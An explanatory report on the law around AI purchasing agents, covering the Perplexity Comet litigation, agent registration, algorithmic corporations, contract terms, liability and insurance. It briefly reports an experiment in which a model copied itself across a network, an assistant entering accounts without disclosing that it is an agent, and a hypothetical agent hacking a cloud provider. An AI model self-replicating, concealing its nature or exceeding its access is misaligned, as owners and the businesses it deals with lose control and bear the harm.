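A supplier's software can run these checks only if it can detect that it is dealing with an agent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts in breach of Amazon's terms of service and without identifying itself as an AI agent.

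A federal court in California ordered Perplexity on March 9, 2026, to keep the assistant out of those accounts. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that the court had suspended the order by early April. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on August 4 and, on September 10, rejected a further attempt by Amazon to block the assistant. The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the claims before it, and its August ruling sent the case back to the lower court, so there is no final judgment.

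Those claims relied on two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had accessed its computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains the technical facts that decided the point. Comet runs on the user's machine. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with the assistant as a tool.

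The ruling doesn't give agents a right to conceal what they are. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open contract and tort claims, and a footnote preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms with users. A shop's terms can therefore still require agents to identify themselves. But if the user is the one accessing the site, the shop may have to enforce those terms against its own customers, which few shops will want to do. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog that published McCarthy's piece, asks whether Amazon could also bring its hacking claims against users.

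The outcome might be different for an agent that runs on its provider's servers and contacts the shop directly, or for one that acts more independently. Cooley warns that such agents carry more legal risk. That risk gives providers a reason to run agents inside the user's browser, where a shop will find it hardest to tell them from people.

### The case for compulsory registration

Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity developed as trade and cities grew and people could no longer deal only with those they knew. In ancient Athens, a man had to be registered as a citizen to own land or enforce a contract in court. One option they raise is to require every AI agent that enters a contract to be registered to an identified person who is legally accountable for everything it does.

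They also warn that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and that users may not be able to control what an agent does with an instruction as general as "go make $1 million". This problem matters more for accidents than for purchases, because attribution rules usually bind users to the contracts their agents make, whether or not the users foresaw them.

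*Law at the Speed of AI* bases its case for compulsory registration on two situations. In one, the injured party finds the agent's owner, but the owner denies responsibility for conduct nobody foresaw. The paper proposes recording the agent's authority in advance, so that the owner can't later claim the conduct was never contemplated. It concedes in a footnote that courts judge foreseeability in negligence by what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so the owner's record doesn't settle whether the conduct was foreseeable.

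In the other situation, nobody can be found because the agent's deployer has died, dissolved or never revealed itself. If businesses refuse to deal with unregistered agents, such an agent can't make contracts with them. The paper compares this to the registration of companies, cars and ships, and accepts that registration doesn't prevent every harm that follows.

The paper also recommends starting registration early, because each unregistered agent makes the task harder later. It especially emphasizes the risk of agents copying themselves, citing an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers on a network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made the computers trivial to break into. Registration wouldn't stop an agent from taking over a computer, but an unregistered copy would have trouble buying more computing power from businesses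 that checked the register.

Arbel and colleagues argue that the market won't achieve this by itself. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had the chance to check its registration. Some agents will present false credentials. Sometimes both sides want secrecy, as in the sale of illegal goods, and other businesses would rather not ask. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them, perhaps by making businesses that don't check jointly liable. They also describe a lighter version limited to areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

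A business can have a sound commercial reason not to ask who is behind an agent. Suppose a shop gets 400 orders a month from unregistered agents, earns $40 on each honest order and loses $400 on each fraudulent one. If four are fraudulent, refusing all 400 would save $1,600 but cost $15,840 in lost profit. The shop will keep accepting these orders unless the law makes accepting them less profitable than refusing them.

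Hadfield and colleagues propose a less strict design. They think it could start with voluntary adoption of existing standards, without a new law or public body, and would let a counterparty ignore identity altogether. This may be enough for purchases between firms, where the pedestrian's problem doesn't arise because a supplier that doubts an agent can ask for payment first.

Mandatory registration makes more sense for agents that sell to consumers. A shopper is unlikely to inspect a certificate before paying a store's agent $400, and if nothing arrives, the money is already lost. Even knowing the seller's correct name may not help if the seller has no money. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes Kevin Werbach's proposal for graded registration, which addresses this problem. Basic registration gives the agent an identifier. The standard grade also records its function, deployer, access to data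 and degree of autonomy, and gives the deployer legal protections in return. Full registration adds a procedure for resolving disputes and a bond. A $10,000 bond would repay 25 shoppers who had lost $400 each.

### Giving agents a corporate form

Arbel and colleagues go further and propose a new kind of company for AI agents to run, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Humans would own it, and their names would be listed in a public registry. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

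The A-corp would act only through cryptographic keys. Suppose the purchasing firm sets one up to buy its supplies. The firm gives a master key to a managing agent, which issues a more limited key, or token, to a second agent that buys stationery. The token might allow orders up to $5,000 until December 31. A supplier would check the token against the registry, and an order for $6,000 would fail. If the order passed, the A-corp couldn't later argue that the second agent had exceeded its authority, because the law wouldn't treat that agent as separate from the A-corp. This would remove most of the uncertainty about apparent authority that suppliers face when they deal with a company's staff.

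The proposal is also meant to influence the agents directly. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. If an A-corp breaks a contract and a court takes its money, its agents can do less. The agents should therefore avoid breaches and share keys only with agents they have reason to trust. A-corps whose agents are careless would run out of money and disappear. The argument applies to any agent that acts to protect the resources it needs, whether or not it has feelings or fears punishment.

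Current agents may not be so careful. Customers talked Anthropic's AI shopkeeper into selling at a loss, for example. Arbel and colleagues could reply that the market would drive out such agents, but each failed A-corp might leave suppliers unpaid.

Limited liability makes this problem worse. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit owners' losses to what they invested. If the purchasing firm put $20,000 into its A-corp and a 43-hour price-feed failure made the A-corp order $240,000 of goods, suppliers might collect about eight cents on the dollar, whereas under the ordinary rules the firm would owe the whole amount. Courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues want them to do so readily here. They defend limited liability partly as a reward for registering, and would accept stricter rules if experience showed a need. Still,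 suppliers could know exactly who owns the A-corp and be worse off than if it didn't exist.

Hadfield and colleagues aren't convinced that agents need legal personality, because existing law can hold people and companies responsible. They also worry that owners would use legal personality to shift liability onto an agent. Legislators are nevertheless considering the idea. Argentina's Congress is considering a bill from President Javier Milei that would give agents legal personality in roughly this form, and Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026.

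### Evasion and copying

A fraudster can register a shell company or pay someone to pose as the owner. A registry that verifies identity makes this more expensive but can't rule it out. It is easier to evade the registry by having an agent shop through a person's browser and account, as Comet's assistant does, without disclosing that it is an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that the benefit of its system grows with the share of agents registered.

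Registration becomes technically harder when agents create copies. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as for one that lasts 20 years. If the purchasing agent created ten short-lived helpers for each of its 10,000 monthly orders, and each helper needed its own entry, the firm would add 100,000 entries a month, nearly all for software that no longer existed. Arbel and colleagues avoid this by registering only the A-corp and its keys. *Law at the Speed of AI* instead proposes recording sub-agents as child entries under the agent that created them, which gives investigators more detail but makes the register much larger.

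When a firm's purchasing agent uses helpers to order toner, the public register needs to list only the purchasing agent and the firm. The firm can give each helper its own token and keep the details in its audit log. If all the helpers shared one token, nobody could tell from the signatures which of them had placed a bad order, and the firm could stop one helper only by cancelling the token they all use.

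### Privacy, cost and gatekeeping

A public registry of agents' permissions can reveal too much about a buyer. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the registry could show that an agent may commit its company to obligations of up to $10,000. A seller might take that figure as the buyer's budget, and in the negotiation experiments some agents paid more once the seller knew their budget. A registry that disclosed only whether a particular order was within the agent's authority would be safer. But a seller could still find any limit below $10,000 to within a dollar by asking about 14 times, halving the range each time. The registry should therefore answer queries only about orders the agent has already signed.

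Whoever runs the registry would also learn from these queries which firms deal with each other and how often. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that the registry hold only identities and basic legal records, not the contents of contracts. Hadfield and colleagues mention another risk to privacy, that people may have to prove they aren't AI agents.

Pseudonyms create a conflict between privacy and reputation. If the purchasing firm cheats supplier A, supplier B can't tell that 7F31 and C920 are the same customer. The registry could add up complaints across all of a firm's pseudonyms, but someone must decide how long to keep them. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one broken contract, perhaps accidental, should blacklist an agent permanently. They cite economic research in which permanent records encourage good behaviour in some settings, while erasing them works better in others.

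A flat registration fee costs small users more per order. If an entry cost $100 a year, the firm with 120,000 annual orders would pay less than a tenth of a cent per order, a shop with 1,200 orders about 8 cents, and a shopper who makes 30 purchases $3.33. It would make more sense for the shopper's provider to hold one registration and keep a private record of which customer placed each order. The provider would have to disclose the customer's name when there was good cause, as the registry would for a firm.

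Whoever controls admission can also use it against competitors. A payment network might favour agents that use its own services, and a marketplace with its own shopping agent might recognise no others. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the Ninth Circuit's opinion that an injunction against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice", MediaPost reports. A compulsory register would give its operator even more power, since a mistaken suspension could halt about 333 of the purchasing firm's orders, worth $133,000, in a day.

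*Law at the Speed of AI* would require the registry to be independent of every AI operator and deployer, and would let a government accredit a private registry instead of running one. Such a registry would still rely on whoever maintains the paper's protocols to specify and certify them. An agent's owner should at least get reasons for a refusal, a quick appeal and, unless there are signs of fraud, time to correct a mistake before suspension.

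### What a register does for a wrong order

The supplier could not have learned from any of these registers that the purchasing firm's agent had ordered cartridges for a printer the firm didn't own. The agent is genuine, its registration is active, the firm is real and the order is below $5,000. The other ordinary errors among the month's 50 wrong orders would pass for the same reasons. If the registry's record of the agent's authority blocks a $40,000 order, it does so through the spending limit, which would work as well in a signed mandate or in the firm's own ordering tool. Amazon complained that Comet's assistant might not choose the best product or price, which the Ninth Circuit found weak as evidence of harm. The same complaint would apply to an assistant that identified itself on every page.

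Registration may still reduce errors indirectly. A purchasing firm that its suppliers can identify has more reason to test its agent, although it already pays for most of the agent's mistakes. If profiles list the model each agent uses, a provider that finds a fault in one version can warn every firm running it.

A register can also shorten a run of bad orders, such as the one during the 43-hour price-feed failure, if a supplier notices something odd and uses the register to reach the responsible manager. For this to work, the entry has to include a phone number answered at night by someone who can stop the agent.

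## Stopping the agent, undoing the contract and paying for the loss

When a supplier calls at night about 40 identical toner orders, the firm should stop its agent before investigating the cause. Every hour the agent keeps running adds orders, and the earlier ones become harder to cancel as suppliers ship them. The loss depends on how fast the firm acts and what it agreed with its suppliers beforehand. Banks, providers and insurers usually pay little of it.

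### The first hours

A sensible order of work is:

1. Switch off the ordering tool itself, along with any helper agents and automatic retries.
2. Cancel the agent's payment cards, supplier logins, keys and signed mandates. Otherwise another copy of the agent, or a thief, could still use them.
3. Save the log and search it for every order that shares the likely cause, such as the same price feed, model version or product page. The search should go back to the last order that someone has checked and found correct.
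4. Tell the affected suppliers which orders are wrong and ask them not to ship. Tell the insurer as well, because policies usually require prompt notice.
5. Cancel, return or renegotiate the orders, starting with those that are about to ship and that the firm can't send back.
6. Claim against anyone else who may be responsible.
7. Fix the cause, rerun the bad orders as tests, and restart the agent on goods the firm can return.

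Halting the agent comes before diagnosing the fault because a false alarm is cheap. The firm in the running example places about 14 orders an hour. If delaying an order costs $20, an unnecessary one-hour halt costs about $280, whereas a fault that spoils every order commits the firm to about $5,600 in that hour. If the firm would lose all of that money, halting makes sense when the chance of a real fault is above 5%. If it would lose only $80 on each bad order, halting makes sense above 25%.

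At first the loss grows faster than the number of orders, because suppliers can easily cancel only what they haven't shipped. Suppose they ship each order six hours after receiving it and cancel for free until then. After that, they take back four out of five boxes, which costs the firm $15 per returned box, and the firm pays full price for the rest.

| Time until the halt | Wrong orders | Money committed | Loss after cancellations and returns |
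|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14 | $5,600 | $0 |
| 1 day | 333 | $133,000 | $23,000 |
| 1 week | 2,333 | $933,000 | $207,000 |

A firm that halts its agent within an hour but waits until the next day to call its suppliers loses much of this advantage.

The message to suppliers should list order numbers and say what is wrong with each. It helps with any order the agent places later, because the supplier then has reason to know that the agent is faulty. It won't release the firm from earlier orders under a rule like article 8 of the Model Law, since it doesn't change what the supplier knew when it accepted them. Staff should also avoid using the goods, because a party that discovers a mistake and carries on as if the contract stood can lose the right to undo it.

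A firm with no right to cancel may still save money by refusing goods early. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, if a buyer backs out before accepting the goods, the seller can usually claim its lost profit or the fall in the goods' market value. The seller can claim the full price mainly when it can't resell the goods. If the supplier makes $80 on a $400 box of toner, backing out might cost the firm about $80 plus the supplier's expenses.

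### Terms to agree before anything goes wrong

A firm that buys regularly from the same suppliers can agree with them in advance what happens to a wrong order. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains clauses for this purpose. The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are developing them together so that businesses can adopt the substance of the Model Law by contract where no legislature has enacted it. Version 7, dated May 28, 2026, appears to be the latest the Institute has published. It is a working draft that the Institute's governing bodies have not approved.

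Two firms can put the clauses in a framework agreement that governs all their later orders, or an online marketplace can put them in its terms of use. One clause carries over the Model Law's rule on contracts that no person reviewed.

The parties first choose which automated systems are "eligible". They can list particular systems, set technical specifications or functional requirements, or allow any system suitable for making or performing contracts. A list could cause problems for a firm whose provider updates its model, because if it names the old version, the new one may not be eligible. Under one version of the draft, the firm would then bear the effects of whatever the agent did, compensate the supplier for its losses, and possibly lose the right to call any result unexpected. With functional requirements, such as "checks every order against the agreed price limit", the system would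 be more likely to remain eligible after an update.

The parties also have to define an "unexpected outcome". Suppose their contract lets the purchasing agent buy office supplies for up to $5,000 an order. In the agent's own settings, the firm has listed the 12 cartridges that fit its printers, but the software fails to apply the list, and the agent orders a $400 box of a different kind. The draft has three definitions, and the result depends on which one the parties chose:

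- An outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract. The cartridges are office supplies and cost less than $5,000, so the firm has to pay.
- An outcome is unexpected if the parties could not reasonably have expected it, given the kind of system and what it is for. The firm probably has to pay here too, since both sides know that AI agents sometimes pick the wrong product. A $100,000 box of toner would be different.
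- An outcome is unexpected if it departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract. The order breaks the firm's list, so the supplier may bear the loss even though it never saw the list.

The supplier could dispute the last result because another clause requires each party to make its settings match the parameters in the contract. A private list of cartridges arguably goes beyond those parameters.

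The draft keeps the Model Law's default, which binds the party using the system, and offers four options for exceptions. The table applies each option to the $400 box, assuming that the parties chose the definition based on the user's settings and that the order counts as unexpected.

| Option | What the firm must do | Who bears the loss if the firm gives notice the same day | Who bears it if the firm waits a month |
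|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Supplier | Supplier |
| B | Object promptly and get the supplier's agreement | Firm, unless the supplier agrees | Firm, unless the supplier agrees |
| C | Give prompt notice that it rejects or accepts the order | Supplier | Unclear |
| D | Give prompt notice that it rejects the order | Supplier | Firm |

Option B doesn't use the definition. Its test is whether the firm could reasonably have expected the action, but even if it could not, the firm still needs the supplier's agreement to undo the contract. This gives the firm little more than a right to discuss the matter with the supplier, though a supplier that wants to keep a good customer may well take the box back.

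Option A is too generous to the firm, because the supplier could learn months later that a completed sale never bound its customer. Option C requires notice but doesn't state what happens without it. It also lets the firm keep an unexpected order that turns out to be a bargain. Option D is the clearest of the four and gives the firm a reason to check its orders quickly. The draft doesn't define "promptly", so the parties should replace it with a period such as three working days.

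If the supplier bears the loss, it gets the box back and may lose only the cost of delivery. It would lose far more on goods made to order. A supplier of such goods should insist on the definition based on the contract's own parameters, and the firm can still protect itself by attaching its list of 12 cartridges to the contract. The supplier's software could then reject the wrong box before anyone packs it. These clauses bind only the two parties, so they wouldn't let the firm recover goods or money from an outsider.

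### A week to cancel

A cancellation right avoids arguments about what anyone expected. For a company whose staff review their agent's purchases weekly, IMDA's working group suggests contracts that let the company reverse a purchase within a week. Ten days would be safer, because an order placed just after Monday's review won't reach a reviewer until the following Monday, when a one-week right is about to expire.

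A supplier might grant such a right because it costs very little on ordinary stock. If the firm cancels 0.5% of its orders and each cancellation costs the supplier $15, the average cost is 7.5 cents an order. A supplier that makes $80 on each order would accept that cost to win the firm's business, or it could pass the cost on by charging the firm a $15 restocking fee for each cancellation.

The supplier would mainly worry that a customer would cancel orders that weren't mistakes. Suppose the firm orders $4,800 of paper and the market price falls 10% within the week. If the firm had an unrestricted right to cancel, it could buy the same paper for $4,320 and leave the supplier with the loss. The supplier could protect itself by limiting cancellations to unopened goods and to 1% of orders, or by requiring the firm to show from its log that the agent departed from its instructions. Sellers of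 flights, fresh food and custom parts would probably refuse to offer a right to cancel even with these limits, because they may be unable to resell cancelled or returned orders.

IMDA's group worried that a party with more bargaining power could reserve for itself the right to cancel any contract made by an agent. For example, a marketplace could cancel a sale because a shopper's agent had found a very low price, but the shopper would have no matching right if the agent overpaid.

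### Proving which terms applied

A right to return the toner is of little use if the supplier's website no longer mentions it and the firm kept no copy. The Legal Context Protocol is an open standard for preserving the terms of an agent's purchase. It came from the software company Integra Ledger and the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that runs private dispute resolution. Other contributors include Google, IBM and the furniture retailer Wayfair.

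According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, published in June 2026, a purchase works roughly as follows:

1. The supplier publishes its terms where software can find them. The Legal Context Protocol draft specification gives every website the same address for a small file that points to them.
2. Before ordering, the agent retrieves the terms and checks them against a cryptographic fingerprint that the supplier quoted for the transaction.
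3. If the terms are acceptable, the agent goes ahead, and its software records the fingerprint with the payment. Both sides keep a copy of the terms.
4. In a later dispute, either side recalculates the fingerprint from its copy. A match shows that this was the text in force at the time of the order.

Suppose the terms allowed returns within 14 days and the supplier has since changed its page to "no returns". The firm can prove what the old text was and send back the $400 box. If the original terms ruled out returns, the same proof helps the supplier.

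The specification has four levels, and a supplier can stop at any of them. At the first and simplest, the agent only finds the terms, and going ahead counts as consent. The second adds the fingerprint. At the third, the agent signs its acceptance. According to the Legal Context Protocol documents, the buyer then can't claim that it never consented, though the signature doesn't settle whether the agent had authority to consent. The signature mostly protects the supplier, so a firm should think carefully before letting its agent sign.

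The fourth level connects the transaction to services such as arbitration, escrow and returns. The American Arbitration Association has an interest in arbitration, but its *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes* page states that the protocol requires no particular process for disputes and that the Association has no seat on the committee governing the protocol. The Legal Context Protocol documents note that if the parties choose the Association's commercial arbitration, courts in over 170 countries can enforce the result under an international convention.

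That matters for a large international contract, but a box of toner isn't worth an arbitration. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* page acknowledges that resolving disputes afterwards can be uneconomic for many small transactions. Its alternatives include checking delivery before releasing payment and settling accounts in batches. A monthly batch would suit the purchasing firm well. No single wrong order justifies a lawyer's time, but 50 of them are worth $20,000, and a manager could settle each supplier's share in one call.

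The protocol can't make a bad order less likely or release anyone from it. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* says the protocol does not solve model mistakes or problems with an agent's authority.

### Getting the money back through the bank

After a bad purchase, a shopper may first think of disputing the card payment. American law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transactions, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card if they give adequate notice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Card networks often reduce these limits to zero.

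These limits clearly help if a thief takes over the agent, but it is much less clear that they help if the agent makes a mistake. The bank can argue that the shopper permitted the purchase by giving the agent the card to buy things. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* says that the American rule on debit cards and other electronic transfers has no clear framework for an agent that buys the wrong item or quantity. A signed mandate that covers the purchase would further weaken the shopper's position.

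Providers may send users to the bank anyway. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for purchases an agent makes on their behalf and require them to monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with the bank or payment company. OpenAI could therefore send a shopper whose agent bought 100 mugs to the bank, and the bank could treat the payment as authorised.

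If the bank reverses the payment, the loss usually moves to the shop, which may have delivered exactly what the agent ordered. Total Retail expects these disputes, known as chargebacks, to become more common and some shops to block agents as a result. A chargeback doesn't cancel the contract by itself, so the shop could still demand payment. This route helps the purchasing firm even less if it pays its suppliers by bank transfer, because the rules on electronic transfers protect only consumers' accounts.

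### Claiming against the provider

A provider's contract usually protects it from having to pay when its agent ignores a clear instruction. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that build on its models, provide outputs "as is". Neither side can claim lost profits or the cost of buying substitute goods from the other, and most other claims are limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic promises to defend customers against third parties' claims only when these concern intellectual property.

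If the purchasing firm pays $3,000 a month for such a service, the most it could recover is $36,000, or 15% of the $240,000 it committed during the 43-hour price-feed failure. The firm would first have to show that Anthropic broke the contract, which is difficult because Anthropic doesn't promise accurate outputs and makes the customer responsible for deciding where people should review them.

Such terms are common, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026). The law firm says customers may bear the whole loss even if they configured the agent correctly. It lists incorrect orders to suppliers among the likely harms that standard promises of compensation don't cover. Many contracts also don't give the customer a right to suspend the agent in real time, see its logs or get the provider's help with an investigation. These rights matter at least as much as the cap for a purchasing firm,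 because they affect how soon it can stop a fault.

Providers have a reason to limit their liability. A model used by 1,000 firms could fail for all of them at once, and if each lost $240,000, the provider would owe $240 million. But a cap based on fees gives the provider little reason to prevent expensive errors. A reasonable compromise would be a higher cap for failures within the provider's control, such as an ordering tool that ignores a spending limit or an update released without notice. Clifford Chance thinks customers can negotiate better terms for expensive or custom-built agents, though perhaps not for off-the-shelf ones. It expects providers to offer more as adoption grows.

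The European Union's new Product Liability Directive doesn't offer a way around these contracts when the only loss is money. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, without proof of fault. IMDA notes that it applies to AI systems placed on the EU market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Under its recitals, "pure economic loss", meaning money lost without any such harm, doesn't trigger liability by itself.

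Paying for 100 unwanted mugs is a purely financial loss, so the shopper probably can't claim for it under the Directive. The shopper might have a claim if the agent wiped a folder of family photographs while placing the order. The purchasing firm couldn't claim even for lost files, because the Directive covers only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. Both can still rely on ordinary contract law or negligence, subject to the provider's terms.

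### Insurance

Ordinary business insurance is poorly suited to these losses. General liability insurance mostly covers injuries and damaged property, and cyber insurance mostly covers break-ins and lost data. A firm whose own agent buys the wrong cartridges has suffered none of these, and liability policies usually exclude debts owed under a contract, such as the price of the cartridges.

Some insurers do cover AI errors. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims by customers and others harmed when an AI tool performs worse than expected. These policies are better suited to the furniture chain whose sales agent promises the wrong return period than to the firm whose agent buys the wrong toner, because the firm would need cover for its own losses from orders it is bound by.

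Insuring routine mistakes also makes little sense. If an insurer pays out 60 cents for every dollar of premiums, the firm would pay about $33,000 a month to recover the $20,000 value of its 50 wrong orders. Insurance makes more sense for rare failures. If a 43-hour failure costing $240,000 happens once in ten years, the average loss is $24,000 a year and the premium would be about $40,000. The firm could probably absorb the loss and save the premium, but a much smaller company that the loss might bankrupt would have good reason to pay.

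Insurers face the same problem as providers. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms whose agents fail independently, it would expect about 100 claims a year, worth $24 million in total and spread over many months. If all the firms use one model and a bad update affects every agent, the insurer could face $240 million of claims in a weekend. Insurers will probably limit the total they pay out for failures of any one model, and charge less to a firm that has spending caps and can halt its agent quickly, since both reduce the largest possible claim.

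### Consumers, large firms and small ones

A consumer's best protections come from general consumer law. In the EU, online shoppers usually have 14 days to withdraw from a contract without giving a reason, so a shopper could return the 100 mugs and pay only the postage. The right doesn't cover flights, hotel bookings for particular dates or custom-made goods, so a traveller whose agent booked a flight to Paris, France, instead of Paris, Texas, would have to rely on the airline's own policy. American federal law gives online shoppers no such general right.

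Consumers can't expect to recover much from providers. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, limit its liability to $100 or the customer's payments over the previous six months, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120.

A large firm, by contrast, usually has no statutory right to change its mind, but it can negotiate cancellation periods, demand access to logs and pay staff to watch for trouble. Its suppliers also want to keep its business, which may protect the firm more in practice than any contract clause.

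Small businesses may be worst off, because they generally lack consumers' rights and have little power to negotiate. The European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* describes an expert group that started work in July 2026 on model terms for AI contracting and advice on choosing a system, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. Until suppliers accept such terms, a small shop can protect itself best by giving its agent a card with a low limit and letting it buy only from suppliers that take returns.

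## How standards are beginning to define these measures

A firm that tests its agent, caps the agent's spending and keeps logs still has to decide how much of each precaution is enough. Governments and standards bodies have begun to publish guidance on this, most of it voluntary. So far, the guidance lists sensible measures much more often than it sets a required level for them. It still affects what firms do, because courts, regulators, business partners and insurers can each put pressure on firms to follow a voluntary standard.

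### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard is a published set of requirements or recommendations, usually written by a committee of experts from companies, governments and universities. Nobody has to follow a standard just because it exists.

A court can use a standard to judge whether someone took reasonable care. Suppose a travel agency's AI agent books a client to Paris, France, instead of Paris, Texas, and the client sues for negligence. The judge has to decide what a careful agency would have done before letting software book flights. If travel industry guidance recommends that a person confirm every nonrefundable booking, and the agency skipped that step, it will have to explain why.

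A law can also reward those who follow a standard. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the EU lists them in its Official Journal. Under the AI Act, a high-risk AI system that conforms to a listed standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. A provider can comply in another way, but it must then prove that its method is good enough. Under Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risks.

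Contracts have probably done the most to spread technical standards in payments. Shops that take cards follow the card industry's data security standard mainly because their contracts with banks and payment companies require it. Card networks could also use contracts to spread standards for AI agents, and they already require agents to register before making payments.

A firm can also write a standard into its contract with a provider and add a number that the standard lacks. For example, the provider of the purchasing agent could promise an error rate of no more than 0.5% and refund the month's fee whenever more than 64 of the 10,000 orders are wrong. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.5% would trigger a refund by chance in about 2% of months, while one with an error rate of 1% would do so nearly every month.

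Insurers can require a standard through the application form. Cyber insurers commonly ask whether a firm uses multi-factor authentication, a second check at login. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's policy, alleging that the customer had answered this question wrongly, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. An insurer covering AI agents could ask whether software enforces the agent's spending cap and whether someone can halt the agent at night. A firm that answered yes without checking might find out after a loss that it had no cover.

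### What English law may count as reasonable care

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is the most detailed recent discussion of how a court would judge an AI user's care. It deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal group that the Ministry of Justice backs, published this statement on July 7, 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement isn't binding, as Solicitors Journal notes, but few English cases have dealt with AI, so judges have little else to work from.

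Under English law, a professional must act as a reasonable body of the profession would have. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the statement calls industry guidance and expert evidence a "useful yardstick" for judging this. A court would often also need to examine which AI the defendant deployed and tested, whether the defendant took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether the defendant should have used AI at all.

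In the travel agency's case, the client's lawyer would ask whether anyone had tested the agent on cities that share a name, and whether the agency had looked at any alternative to the model it chose. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* also reports the statement's view that professionals who don't properly investigate an AI system before using it are likely to be in breach of duty, particularly if the system is new or its provider is untested. Failing to oversee the system's outputs is also likely to be negligent, according to the statement.

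In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command that came up for approval. If a court accepts a click on an approval screen as proof of reasonable care, firms will have a reason to collect clicks without worrying about how many errors the reviewers catch. It would be better for a court to ask whether the firm had ever measured what its reviewers miss.

Poor records can also count against a defendant when the defendant's own breach has made something hard to prove. English courts may then treat the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere says this could apply where an application developer should have ensured that certain inputs were recorded but didn't. At present, the parties would have to argue about which inputs those were, but a published logging standard would give the judge a list.

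The taskforce thinks a developer that issues updates to reduce risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman acknowledges that this could discourage helpful updates, but thinks the danger is small because a developer that leaves a known fault unfixed is more likely to face a claim.

A professional may also be negligent for failing to use AI. The statement gives the example of a solicitor who doesn't advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a large volume of documents. By the same reasoning, if AI purchasing agents come to make half as many mistakes as people, a consultant who buys for clients may have to justify buying without one. The law firm DAC Beachcroft cautions that it is unclear how this standard will develop, because professionals differ so much in their resources and adoption of AI.

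The purchasing firm must pay its supplier for the wrong toner no matter how careful it was, so the standard of care matters mainly if the firm sues its provider for negligence and their contract allows the claim. According to A&O Shearman, a court could reduce the damages if the user ignored warnings or failed to intervene when errors first appeared. If the firm missed an alarm during the 43-hour price-feed failure and a court held it half responsible, a $240,000 claim would fall to $120,000 before any contractual cap.

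### Singapore's discussion of reasonable safeguards

IMDA's working group, which discussed AI agents specifically, took the same general approach. An actor that puts too few safeguards in the area it controls would fall short of the standard of care. A deployer can fall short by choosing an unsuitable task for the agent, for example. But the group found it difficult to say what level of safeguards is "reasonable", because a developer that gives an agent more autonomy necessarily leaves more detailed decisions to the software, and someone can always argue afterwards that the developer should have specified more.

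The group illustrated the idea by listing what each actor could have done in its hypothetical case, in which Alice's agent hacked into a cloud provider. The model developer could have trained the model to follow instructions, built in guardrails and disclosed the gaps that remained. The company that assembled the agent could have tested it for obedience and safety, added more protection if the results were poor, and given Alice a way to supervise it. For the purchasing agent, this would mean its provider should test whether it obeys a spending limit and publish how often it doesn't.

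Members disagreed about how much to expect of the model developer. Some thought it should guard only against general risks, such as made-up facts or manipulation through prompts, because nobody could anticipate every later use. Others replied that it should do more because it has the most control over the model. The first group seems more accurate about everyday purchasing mistakes, since a developer can't know which cartridges fit a particular office's printers. The second has a stronger case on prompt injection, which threatens every agent built on the same model.

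For consumers, the group suggested the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". Such a user might be expected to tell the agent to ask before it buys anything, and perhaps to watch what it does. The group worried that constant watching would be a heavy burden, because a general-purpose agent may do something unexpected at any moment. An agent would also save little time for a shopper who had to supervise every click.

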